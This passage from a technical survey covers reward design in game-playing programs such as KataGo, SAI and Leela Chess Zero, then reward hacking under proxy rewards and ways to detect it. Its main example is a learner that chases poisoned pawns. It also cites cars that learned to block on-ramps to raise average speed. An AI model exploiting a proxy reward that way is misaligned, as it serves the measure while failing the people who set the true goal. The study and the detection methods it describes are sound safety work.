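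The 2025 comparison probably also measured an early stage of learning. Its simulator ran at about 3,500 turns a second on a 12-core machine, or roughly 450 million turns in 36 hours. Each 2026 run played about 1.3 billion turns in its first 24 hours. However, the 2025 program had a head start from human games, so the two training histories are not exactly comparable.

Search can also replace a shaping potential, by following a material advantage far enough to show whether it leads to a win. A program with little search depends more on the network's initial evaluation, so shaping can help it more. In Braun's chess program, searches with 600 simulations found the same best move as searches with 10,000 in only 72% of positions, and each doubling of simulations added about 81 Elo points. The Generals.io programs used no search, so shaping may have helped them more than it would help an AlphaZero-type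 chess program.

The experiments do not show whether shaping would still give a program any lead after long training. The superhuman Generals.io program played about 15 times as many turns as each of the eight matched runs. Straka and colleagues expect the benefit of shaping to shrink further at that scale, but they did not train a shaped program for as long.

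## Adding the margin of victory as a secondary aim

When a program is trained only on results, every move that is certain to win has the same value of 1, so the program may choose one that gives up ten points in Go or delays checkmate by thirty moves. Training on the score alone, as with Leela Zero Score, rewards keeping those points but produced a weaker player. Other designers have kept winning as the main aim and added the margin or speed of victory as a secondary one.

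### Slack moves

Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, call these moves slack and note that such moves occasionally lose an advantage. A Go program that gives up nine points of a ten-point lead is still winning, but it may lose the game with its next misjudgment.

In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) measured slack play on the 9×9 board. A strong Leela Zero network and a SAI network set to play for points each played 200 games as White against the same weaker network. Leela Zero won all 200 and SAI won 194. Two strong amateurs then judged 20 wins by each program without knowing which had played. Leela Zero's average margin was 6.3 points and SAI's was 16.0. The amateurs found no slack moves in 11 of Leela Zero's games and 18 of SAI's. Playing for points probably caused few of SAI's six losses, because three strong SAI networks also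 averaged 97% as White against this opponent without that setting.

Chess programs have a similar fault. According to *TCEC S17 SUper FInal report* (glbchess64, 2020), Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, tended to grind opponents down instead of looking for the quickest mate. It sometimes failed to win a won position because the opponent forced a draw by perpetual check, an endless series of checks. Some of these draws may have come from miscalculation rather than slack play.

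### KataGo's score utility

KataGo's search maximises the sum of two utilities. If x is the final margin in points, they are

u_win(x) = +1 for a win and −1 for a loss

u_score(x) = c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

Here b is the width of the board, c is the weight given to the score, and x₀ is the centre of the curve. Wu set c to 0.5 for the first two days of KataGo's main training run and to 0.4 after that. The arctangent multiplied by 2/π lies between −1 and 1, so with c = 0.4 the score adds or subtracts less than 0.4. Every win is then worth more than 0.6 and every loss less than −0.6. A certain win is therefore worth more than a certain loss, whatever the margins.

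At the start of each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the final score that its network predicts. On a full 19×19 board with c = 0.4, outcomes better than the prediction earn these amounts:

| Points above the prediction | Score utility | Average per point |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.066 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.123 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 0.207 | 0.010 |
| 40 | 0.287 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.352 | 0.004 |

Turning a certain loss into a certain win adds 2 to the first utility. An extra point near the prediction adds about 0.013, as much as a 0.7 percentage point increase in winning chances. Moving the centre preserves this incentive in won games. If x₀ stayed at zero, a program 40 points ahead would gain only 0.0025 from another point.

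The upper limit matters when a program can gamble for a huge margin. Suppose a safe move keeps the predicted score, while an invasion gains 100 points one time in ten and otherwise loses 5, and the program wins the game either way. The invasion gains 5.5 points on average, so a bonus proportional to the score would favour it. KataGo's score utility for the invasion is 0.1 × 0.352 − 0.9 × 0.066, or about −0.024, so KataGo would choose the safe move. Similarly, the lower limit keeps KataGo from rejecting a good move because of a small chance of losing very many points.

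KataGo takes the winning part from the network's predicted result. The final margin is unknown during a search, so KataGo averages the score part over a normal distribution with the network's predicted mean and standard deviation. In the earlier example of a Go program that is ahead, the ambitious line gained two more points on average than the cautious one but won 69% of the time instead of 93%. The difference in winning chances is worth 0.48 and the two extra points are worth less than 0.03, so KataGo would choose the cautious line.

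The score also lets KataGo learn from games that are already decided. It plays its training games to the end instead of resigning, but once one side is clearly losing, it searches less and records as few as a tenth of the positions.

In May 2024, KataGo's example configuration, *gtp_example.cfg*, gave the static part of the score utility a default weight of 0.10 and the dynamic part 0.30, which add up to the 0.4 used in the original run. The dynamic part is now centred 20% of the way from the predicted score towards zero. The curve flattens above its centre, so a program that is ahead gains slightly less from an extra point than it loses from dropping one, which favours caution. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that in 2026 KataGo's developers also released networks built on transformers, the design behind large language models. A new network can predict the score more accurately,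 but the weight on the score is set separately in the search.

### SAI's sigmoids

SAI has no separate reward for points. Its network predicts how the chance of winning would change if the player received x extra points:

P(win with x extra points) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + k + x)))

This is the same logistic curve, with the advantage measured in points instead of pawns. The network outputs α, the expected difference in points on the board, and β, which is larger when that estimate is more certain. The number k is the fixed compensation for moving second, positive for White and negative for Black, so α + k is the predicted margin.

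Each training game gives only a win or a loss at one level of compensation, which is too little to determine both α and β. Morandin and colleagues therefore had SAI restart some games from a mid-game position, with the compensation changed so that the position was even by the network's estimate. SAI played about one such branch for every two complete games. In earlier work on a 7×7 board, they could not get accurate values of α and β without branching.

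To play for a larger margin, SAI subtracts imaginary points from the leader's score. A setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far this moves the estimated chance of winning towards 50%. Suppose SAI is 6 points ahead and β is 1, so its chance of winning is 99.75%. A slack move that loses one point lowers this to 99.33%, a difference that errors in the network can easily hide. With λ = 0.5, SAI subtracts about 4.9 points, which lowers the chance to 74.9% before the slack move and 52.3% after it.

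A second setting, μ, determines where the range of imaginary scores begins. With μ = 0, SAI averages its chances over every score from the real one to the fully adjusted one. With μ = λ, it uses only the fully adjusted score. When SAI is behind, the same rule adds imaginary points instead, so the program overestimates its chances.

Morandin and colleagues tested a mild version of the adjustment (λ = 0.5, μ = 0) and a strong one (λ = 1, μ = 0.5). They also tried applying it only when the estimated chance of winning was above 50%. The table gives averages for three strong networks. The margins are from only the games that SAI won.

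| Adjustment | Wins as Black against itself | Wins as White against itself | Wins as White against a weaker network | Average winning margin against the weaker network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 69.2% | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| Mild, always on | 22.5% | 61.8% | 96.8% | 12.3 |
| Mild, above 50% only | 31.7% | 64.2% | 97.7% | 17.7 |
| Strong, always on | 0.8% | 50.8% | 85.2% | 28.9 |
| Strong, above 50% only | 26.8% | 52.5% | 90.7% | 36.2 |

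Against the weaker opponent, the mild adjustment with a threshold more than doubled the margin without visibly reducing wins. Between equal players, the strong adjustment without a threshold almost eliminated Black's wins. White received 7.5 points of compensation, but SAI estimated that 7 would be fair, so Black starts half a point behind. Adding imaginary points makes Black's position look better than it is, so Black has less incentive to make up that half point. The threshold removes the imaginary points and restores most of Black's wins.

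Imaginary points can help a player who is far behind a weaker opponent. When Black started with two extra stones and White received 6.5 points, two of the three strong networks won less than 5% of their games as White. With λ = 0.5, these two won 12.0% and 22.5%. The third network did not improve, and raising λ to 1 brought no further gain. High values of λ weakened the program when used in training, so Morandin and colleagues mostly kept λ at 0 or 0.1 there.

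### Ranking outcomes instead of pricing them

In both KataGo and SAI, someone has to choose how much a point should matter. Schmidt and colleagues replaced that choice with an order of preference. When speed is the second aim, a quick win ranks highest, followed by a slow win, a draw, a slow loss and a quick loss. A player's reward is the share of recent self-play games with a worse outcome for its side, rescaled to run from −1 to +1. A win in 20 moves therefore gets a high reward while most wins take 40 moves, and a lower one once most take 15.

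The network predicts the probabilities of a win, a loss and a draw, and how many plies remain if the game is won or lost. The program then looks up the current reward for each outcome and takes the average. The network cannot usefully learn to predict the rewards themselves because they keep changing.

Schmidt and colleagues also tested a version that gives more weight to the result itself. It treats each pair of recent games as a match, in which a better result earns a full point and a better tiebreak, such as a faster win, earns only α. (This α has nothing to do with SAI's.) If the recent games include W wins and L losses, and i is an outcome's place in the ranking, counted from 0 for the worst, the rewards are

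loss: −1 + (L − αL + 2αi) / (L + W − 1)

win: 1 − (W − αW + 2α(L + W − 1 − i)) / (L + W − 1)

draw: (1 + α)(L − W) / (2(L + W))

Setting α to 1 gives the plain ranking. Suppose the first player won 61 of 101 recent games and lost 40. In the current position, the network gives that player a 60% chance of winning in 11 plies, a 35% chance of losing in 14 and a 5% chance of a draw. The win ranks at i = 80 and the loss at i = 10.

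| Outcome | Probability | Reward, α = 1 | Reward, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win in 11 plies | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.495 |
| Loss in 14 plies | 0.35 | −0.800 | −0.700 |
| Draw | 0.05 | −0.208 | −0.156 |
| Value of the position | | 0.070 | 0.044 |

Ranking every win above every loss avoids setting an exchange rate between speed and winning, but the program can still risk a loss for a faster win. With α = 1, the slowest win in this sample (i = 40) earns −0.20 and the slowest loss (i = 39) earns −0.22. A gamble with equal chances of the fastest win, worth 1, and the slowest loss averages 0.39, so a program maximizing expected reward would choose it over a guaranteed slowest win. With α = 0.5, the slowest win earns 0.095 and the slowest loss −0.41, but the gamble still averages about 0.14, slightly more than the guaranteed win. A small enough α would make the guaranteed win score higher, but the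 designer would then have to decide how much speed should count relative to winning.

### The opposition game

Schmidt and colleagues tested ranking on a simplified chess endgame. Two kings start on opposite back rows of a board 3 squares wide and 9 long, and the players take turns moving their king one square in any direction. A player wins by capturing the other king or reaching the opponent's back row. The game is a draw after 180 plies. Perfect play from each of the nine starting positions produces a winner, but careless play can lead to positions where neither side can win.

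They trained AlphaZero-type programs with four reward functions:

- the result alone: +1, 0 or −1;
- a hand-tuned reward for speed, which falls in a straight line from +1 for an immediate win to 0 at the 180-ply limit, with losses as the mirror image;
- the plain ranking;
- the ranking with α = 0.5.

After every 25 training games, each program played 18 games against a perfect player, two from each starting position. Schmidt and colleagues scored these matches with the hand-tuned reward and counted the shortfall in demerits, so perfect play receives 0 and losing every game instantly would receive 18. A win in 11 plies is worth 0.94, so a program that lets such a game run out the clock receives 0.94 demerits.

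The programs trained on the result alone took a long time to stop making moves that led to timeouts. They never reached 0 demerits, partly because they did not resist as long as possible in lost positions. Programs trained on the hand-tuned reward learned perfect play quickly, but they had the advantage of training on the measure used in the test. Programs trained on the plain ranking started slowly, because random play gives no useful record of outcomes to rank, but then also learned perfect play quickly. With α = 0.5, the program learned faster at first, then stalled for a while near 5 demerits. It kept making moves that were winning in theory but delayed the end until time ran out.

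That plateau is direct evidence that slack moves can turn wins into draws. The rest of the comparison partly reflects the measure, which penalises slow wins and quick losses even when the result is right. The game is also very small, and Schmidt and colleagues left tests on larger games to future work.

### Leela Chess Zero's endgames

Leela Chess Zero's developers also chose speed as the second aim. Their *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) introduced the moves-left head, an extra network output that predicts how much longer the game will last. *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021) lists it among the program's additions to the AlphaZero design. The developers hoped it would lead the search to shorter wins and reduce "shuffling", moves that keep a won position without making progress. They also planned to use it in training games so that the network would learn to avoid shuffling by itself.

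Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* gives the default settings. Game length affects the program's choice of move only when its evaluation is above 0.80 or below −0.80 on a scale from −1 to +1, which means an expected score above 90% or below 10%. Moves that shorten the game earn a bonus when the program is winning, and moves that lengthen it earn one when the program is losing. The bonus grows with the change in game length but never exceeds 0.03, or 1.5 percentage points of expected score. It can therefore change the choice between moves that are almost equally good, but it is too small to make the program choose a likely draw over a clear win.

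Other settings deal with won endgames more directly. Once the search finds a forced checkmate, it marks the position before it as won instead of averaging the mate with weaker lines. It also treats a position that repeats within the search as a draw, which removes much of the incentive to repeat positions. An option, off by default, uses endgame tables, which list the correct result of every position with few pieces, to restrict the program to the winning moves that make progress fastest.

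Pushing a program to win faster cannot help when it is unable to identify the winning moves. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, cite earlier tests in which some five-piece endgames were far too hard for Leela Chess Zero's strongest network, even with a deep search.

### When the margin can still cost a win

A plain material bonus can rank a draw above a win. At 0.05 per pawn, a draw that ends twelve pawns ahead earns 0.60, while a win that ends nine pawns behind earns 0.55. KataGo's bonus is small and depends on the same final margin that decides the game. Leela Chess Zero's is smaller still and applies only when the game is nearly decided. Both bonuses are too small to rank a certain loss above a certain win, so any harm must come from choices between uncertain outcomes.

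One such choice arises when KataGo is losing. In the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, Wu describes a position where a simple move loses by about 4 points and a complicated one loses by 20 on average but sometimes wins. Suppose the complicated move either wins by 1 point or loses by 21. With c = 0.4 on a full board and x₀ at −20, the simple move has a utility of −0.82, and the complicated move has a higher utility only if it wins more than about 9% of the time. A program that maximized only its chance of winning would choose the complicated move however rarely it won, so the score utility can make KataGo give up as much as 9 percentage points of winning chance here.

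Wu raised the example for a different reason, to show that the average final score is a poor guide to how many points a player is behind. In this position, the program loses by 20 points on average, but 4 extra points would make the game even. Wu changed the score shown to users to an estimate of the points needed to make the game even, but kept the average in the utility out of concern that replacing it would disrupt the utility's mathematics.

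When the network misjudges who is winning, it may give winning and losing moves similar chances, and even a small bonus for points can then decide the move. Husna and Müller tested KataGo on Go endgame puzzles that a solver can work out exactly. In one set, KataGo started from won positions and kept the win in 90.8% of its games against the solver. In one puzzle, it gave high winning chances to both winning and losing moves, and after a longer search it switched from a winning move to a losing one. Husna and Müller report no test with the bonus switched off, so it is unknown how many of the losses the bonus caused.

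They also found that KataGo often chose a winning move other than the one that gained most locally. With its strong network and a short search, it found a winning move in 97.6% of positions in this set, but the locally best move in only 85%. They suggest that KataGo looks for any win. But the result is weak evidence about whether KataGo neglects the margin, because White wins the original puzzles by exactly half a point under perfect play. Any winning move for White keeps that half point, and no move can force more.

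## How the mismatch grows in self-play and how to detect it

A conversion from material to winning chances can match every game in a database and still mislead a program that uses it as a training reward. The players in the database often turned down material they judged unsafe. A program rewarded for material takes more of it, so it reaches a different mix of positions, for which the conversion may no longer be accurate.

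### A calibrated pawn and a learner that seeks it

On the K = 4 curve, a one-pawn lead gives an expected score of 64%. Suppose, ignoring draws, that nine in ten of these leads are ordinary, and the player ahead wins 69% of the time. The other one in ten are traps, where taking the pawn exposed the king or lost too much time, and the player ahead wins only 20% of the time. The average is 0.9 × 69% + 0.1 × 20% = 64.1%, so the curve passes a calibration test on these games.

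If half of a learner's one-pawn leads are traps, and it wins 69% of games from ordinary leads and 20% from traps, it wins 0.5 × 69% + 0.5 × 20% = 44.5% of the games in which it leads by a pawn. The reward is the same for both kinds of lead because the material count is +1 in each. Once traps make up more than 39% of its leads, the learner would win more often with level material.

Traps can multiply because opponents defend their ordinary pawns but may leave a "poisoned" pawn free to take. The table shows a learner that either wins one pawn or stays level in each of 100 games. At first it plays like the players in the database, and then it takes 24 more poisoned pawns.

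| Per 100 games | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary one-pawn leads | 27 | 27 |
| Traps | 3 | 27 |
| Level games | 70 | 46 |
| Wins predicted from material | 54.2 | 57.6 |
| Actual wins | 54.2 | 47.0 |

A learner that valued traps correctly would enter them only if the plain bonus were very large, above 0.6 per pawn, because a trap has an expected result of −0.6, against 0 for a level game. With a smaller bonus, the learner enters traps only while it values them as ordinary leads, and self-play can prolong that error.

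### Errors shared by both sides

In self-play, the same network usually plays both colours. If it rates the poisoned pawn as safe to take, it also tends to overlook the refutation, the line of play that punishes the capture. Suppose the opponent finds the refutation one time in ten, and the extra pawn is otherwise as good as an ordinary lead. The side that took the pawn then wins 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 69% = 64.1% of these games, exactly the average in the database. The value function learns that the capture is sound, although it would win only 20% of games against an opponent who always found the refutation.

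Refitting the curve on the learner's own games makes the error worse. When half of the learner's leads are traps, the side ahead wins about 67% of the time in self-play, so the refitted curve values a pawn more highly than before. Against outside opponents, the learner wins 44.5% of the time from the same leads.

Even without a material reward, training against a narrow set of opponents causes similar problems. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to compete in contests such as sumo wrestling. After long training, some did well against the opponent they had trained with but not against opponents trained from a different random start. In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid report that Generals.io programs trained against opponents with some randomness in their moves concentrated on exploiting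 the random mistakes. They therefore had the training opponents always play their most probable move.

### Ratings against related programs

Matches between versions of one program can hide weaknesses that the versions share. This may partly explain why Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, measured a much lower rating for their program against SAI than against its own predecessors.

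In a smaller example from their 2025 Generals.io experiments, Straka and Schmid added shaping and then population training, in which several programs train against one another. They ran 2,000 games between each pair of programs.

| Opponent | Shaped program's win rate | Win rate after population training | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shaped program | | 70.2% | 149 |
| The unshaped program | 71.9% | 78.4% | 61 |
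| The program that copied human moves | 73.6% | 73.6% | 0 |

Population training would have appeared to add 149 rating points if the rating had been based only on matches with the previous version, but it brought no improvement against the program that copied human moves. The reward stayed the same, so a material proxy did not cause the discrepancy.

### Correction from game results

If the designer still rewards winning, self-play also corrects the mismatch. In a trap, an opponent who misses the refutation wins 31% of the time, and one who finds it wins 80%. Finding it raises the opponent's expected result by 0.98, from −0.38 to 0.60. With a bonus of 0.05 per pawn, the opponent would have to give up about 20 pawns before the lost material outweighed this gain. Training therefore strongly reinforces the refutation once the opponent has played it a few times, and the capture starts to lose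 games and becomes rarer.

This correction is missing when the learner's only target is material, as in SigmaZero, so a refutation that gives checkmate earns nothing extra unless it also wins pieces.

Even when the reward is the game's result, the opponent has to find the refutation before the program can learn from it. If the refutation takes five consecutive moves and the policy plays each one 10% of the time, sampling from the policy produces it on average once in 100,000 attempts. Tree search improves those odds, but a refutation deeper than the search can remain undiscovered for a long time. A program can also forget a refutation it has learned. When the capture becomes rare, training games no longer contain the positions in which the refutation matters, and the capture may start to work again.

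Bansal and colleagues reduced forgetting by choosing training opponents from earlier versions. In sumo between two-legged robots, the robot that trained only against the latest version won 25% of its games against robots trained in other ways, while one that trained against versions from the most recent half of training won 63%. Four-legged robots did best when their opponents were sampled from the entire history, winning 50% of their games, compared with 34% when they trained only against the latest version.

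In Generals.io, Straka and colleagues deployed a network whose parameters were a running average over training, instead of the latest network. From 4,000 training iterations onward, the averaged network was stronger than the latest one at every checkpoint of three large runs, by a mean of 65 Elo points. They suggest that it retains replies to opponents that the latest network no longer meets. Averaging also smooths out abrupt changes from single updates, and their comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

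Self-play rewarded only for game results can still produce a player with clear weaknesses. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a theoretical reason for this in two-player zero-sum games whose only equilibrium requires random choice, such as rock-paper-scissors. Simple self-play circles around the equilibrium, so the latest version stays exploitable even though the average over training converges. Chess and Go have optimal policies without random choice, so this result does not directly apply to them. The overaggressive Generals.io program of 2025 also came from unshaped self-play. An exploitable weakness in a shaped program is therefore weak evidence against its reward, unless comparable unshaped programs lack that weakness.

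### When a proxy and the true reward can disagree

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Switching from one of these policies to the other then raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Counting the bedroom as well makes the proxy unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. A higher proxy score then means at least one more counted room is clean, and a dirty kitchen can at most cancel that gain.

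That guarantee fails if the robot may choose at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues' main theorem generalises this failure. It covers Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The set of policies must include some policy together with all sufficiently similar ones (formally, it must contain an open set). If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, either one of them gives every policy in the set the same return, or they rank all the policies in it identically. The theorem applies to the set of all randomised policies and to the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best return,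 so considering only good players does not avoid the problem.

The proof is simplest if a policy may choose a plan at random before the game and keep to it. Two unhackable rewards share a best policy and a worst one, and mixing these in different proportions produces every possible return. Suppose some policy has the same true return as a mixture that uses the best policy 30% of the time, but the same proxy return as a mixture that uses it 50% of the time. A mixture that uses it 40% of the time then has a higher true return than that policy but a lower proxy return. To rule this out, the matching proportion must be the same under both rewards for every policy, which means both rewards give the same ranking of all policies.

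Potential-based shaping passes this test against a fixed opponent because it preserves the ranking. A plain material bonus fails if it reverses even one comparison, as in the queen-sacrifice example.

Skalse and colleagues proved that for a finite set of policies, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original proof. If each policy is represented by a list of the discounted number of times it makes each move in each position, these lists must not all lie on one straight line.

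The same paper proves a parallel result for wrong models of an environment. If a policy may depend on the history of play, two models that rank policies differently must disagree about which policy in some pair is better, unless one model rates all policies as equal. The paper does not discuss self-play, but a training opponent works like a model of the opponents a program will meet later. If the training opponent plays differently from the later ones, a policy can improve against it and get worse against them, even when the reward is only for winning.

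These theorems prove that a harmful change exists, but not that a learner will make it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability alone does not determine whether the resulting policy performs well or badly. Skalse and colleagues also call their definition strict, because it counts a disagreement between two policies even if no learner would ever reach them.

### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

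*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains how a proxy can help early in training and do harm later. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Their explanation treats a policy's visit counts as a point in space. The achievable points form a region with flat faces and corners. A policy's return is a weighted sum of its visit counts, so each reward corresponds to a fixed direction in this space. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90° apart, moving straight along the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

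The pawn example matches this pattern if one-pawn leads come in ten kinds, nine ordinary and one a trap. At the start, the learner wins no pawns and wins 50 of 100 games. The proxy rewards all ten kinds equally, so it rises fastest when they all increase together. When each kind occurs in three of the 100 games, the learner wins 54.2. If opponents then allow no more ordinary leads, only traps can still increase. Wins fall to 47.0 while the number predicted from material keeps rising.

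Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments on small mazes, trees and randomly generated tasks, with randomly generated rewards. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. That percentage depends on how they generated the tasks and rewards, so it is not an estimate of the risk in chess.

They also derived a rule for stopping in time. The designer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards. Training stops when

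proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × ‖R₁‖

where ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy's direction within the region. In the pawn example, θ is about 74° and ‖R₁‖ is 0.95, so the threshold is 0.92. The gain per unit of distance is 0.95 while all ten kinds increase, and 0.71 when only traps do. The rule therefore stops the learner at 54.2 wins.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every such fall, but it also reduced the reward by an average of 10% to 44%, depending on the environment. If the designer sets θ too low, the guarantee no longer holds. The theory also assumes a fixed environment, but in self-play the opponent changes, which alters the achievable visit counts.

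### Limiting the drift from known play

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as the play in a database of human games. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations that the base policy reaches. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. By this definition, the learner that falls from 54.2 wins to 47.0 is reward hacking.

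If r is the correlation, and σ_R and σ_P are the standard deviations of the true reward and the proxy under the base policy, their theorem gives

true gain / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ_P − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

The quantity χ² measures how far the learner's situations and moves have drifted from those of the base policy. It grows quickly when the learner often reaches situations that the base policy rarely does.

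If we treat each game as a single choice between an ordinary lead, a trap and level material, then r = 0.63. The next table compares two ways of raising the number of one-pawn leads from 30 to 54.

| | Same proportion of traps as before | All the extra leads are traps |
|---|---|---|
| Drift, χ² | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Change in wins guaranteed by the theorem | At least +1.9 | At least −9.6 |
| Actual change in wins | +3.4 | −7.2 |

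The material gain is the same in both columns, so the danger can be detected only from the drift. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for drift from the proxy. In all five of their test environments, policies trained with this penalty earned more true reward than the base policy, while policies trained on the proxy alone earned less. In a traffic simulation, for example, self-driving cars rewarded for average speed learned to block the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely.

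The theorem requires that the learner reach only situations that the base policy also reaches. A program that starts by playing random moves and becomes stronger than any human cannot meet this condition. The penalty is better suited to improving a program that already copies human games, but even then it discourages good new ideas along with traps.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward. A chess designer might use several sets of piece values as the proxies, but all of them would reward capturing a poisoned pawn. The designer would need to include proxies that also measure something besides material, such as king safety.

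*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) considers what happens when a learner strongly optimises a proxy with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. As the tail of the errors becomes heavier relative to that of the true goal, strong optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. Expected scores in chess lie between 0 and 1, so the errors of a calibrated conversion from material to expected score cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. But a strong optimiser can still favour a few badly overvalued positions.

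*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, there is a proxy and a limit on an agent's capabilities that together improve on current performance. With such a proxy, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the true goal. Like Karwowski and colleagues' result, this allows a proxy to help a limited learner and harm a stronger one, but it does not show at what point a material reward starts to do harm.

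### Testing against independent opponents

To detect a mismatch, a designer can save versions of the program throughout training and test them against a fixed panel of opponents from outside the training run. The panel should include programs of different designs, programs trained with other rewards and, if possible, human players. It also has to cover the right range of strength. Pasqualini and colleagues had to replace their first panel because Leela Zero Score lost every game against the second-weakest opponent in it.

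A designer can also train a new opponent specifically to find a program's weaknesses. *GARIP* (2026) freezes a finished program and trains a new opponent against it. In one test game, the new opponent's average return was −1.72 against ordinary self-play programs and −0.04 against programs trained against an average of past policies. A lower return is better for the frozen program, but the spreads over ten runs were 2.22 and 2.84, so the difference could easily be chance. A designer should train several such opponents, since one opponent's failure to find a weakness does not show that a program is safe.

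In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies…*, Ding, Su and colleagues (2022) train one of their programs alongside an opponent whose only task is to exploit it. The program is therefore more likely to face a refutation of its strategy while it can still adapt.

Another test is to train a new program from scratch with the same reward. McKinney, Duan and colleagues, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied rewards that work for the agent trained alongside them but fail when reused for a new one. Piece values that a designer adjusted during a single run could fail in the same way, because they may suit only the positions that program reached.

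### Calibration by material lead and sacrifice tests

The usual calibration test is more informative when the designer groups positions by material lead and uses games against outside opponents. In the example, a one-pawn lead should result in a win 64% of the time but does so only 44.5% of the time. With one position from each of 60 games, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so a gap of 20 points is easy to detect. The same test on self-play games gives a win rate of about 67%, which doesn't reveal the problem.

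Plotting the average material lead and the score against the same outside opponents at each stage of training can give an earlier warning. If the lead keeps growing while the score stops rising, the extra material is no longer helping. Splitting the leads further by how the program won the pawn can help locate the traps.

Positions that require a sacrifice test for the opposite error, refusing to give up material. The designer needs to know the correct move in each, from a solver, endgame tables or a deep search by an independent engine. The set should also include positions where a tempting sacrifice fails, or a program that sacrifices at every opportunity would get a perfect score. Some positions should test whether the program can defend against a sacrifice, because Leela Zero Score also failed to foresee its human opponent's sacrifices.

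For each position, the designer can record the probability the network gives the sacrifice, the value it assigns to the resulting position, and the move it chooses after a search. If the network gives the sacrifice a low probability but chooses it after a search, longer searches are hiding the bias. If the value stays low after the sacrifice, the error is in the value function.

Shaped and unshaped programs should use the same amount of search on the test. With 200 positions, scores of 70% and 80% differ by about 2.3 standard errors. Each reward still needs several training runs, because two programs trained with the same reward can also differ by chance.

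### Fading out the shaping reward

A designer can also reduce the extra reward during training and watch how play changes. Bansal and colleagues used

rₜ = αₜsₜ + (1 − αₜ)R

where sₜ is the extra reward at step t, R is the reward for the result, paid only at the last step, and αₜ falls in a straight line from 1 to 0. The extra rewards taught basic skills such as standing and moving forward, and they lasted for only about 10–15% of training.

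In sumo and in a penalty shoot-out, robots trained this way clearly beat robots that received the extra reward throughout. In sumo, the robots that kept the extra reward learned to stand and move to the centre of the ring. In the shoot-out, kickers carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it, and defenders learned to stay upright but not to defend. The extra rewards were large. A two-legged robot earned 5 points per step for standing, so 200 steps earned as much as a win. A small material bonus in chess would distort play less than rewards of this size.

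For the queen sacrifice with a material bonus of 0.10 per pawn, this formula gives a return of 0.8(1 − α) − 0.9α for the sacrifice and 0.2(1 − α) + 0.3α for the safe line. The sacrifice becomes the better choice once α falls below one third. But by then the policy may rarely try it, so the program needs enough further training to learn that the sacrifice is now better.

*CompetEvo* (2024) fades the extra reward more slowly, so that it reaches zero either halfway through training or at the end. The second schedule leaves no time to train on the result alone, so habits that the extra reward encouraged may survive.

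The designer can also use fading as a test by training two copies of one saved version, keeping the bonus in one and fading it out in the other. Both copies need the same amount of further training, because otherwise the faded copy might improve just from playing more games. If the faded copy then scores better against outside opponents and finds more sacrifices, the bonus was holding the program back. If the two copies remain equally strong, comparing them with a third program trained without the bonus from the start can show whether the bonus's effects lasted after it was removed.
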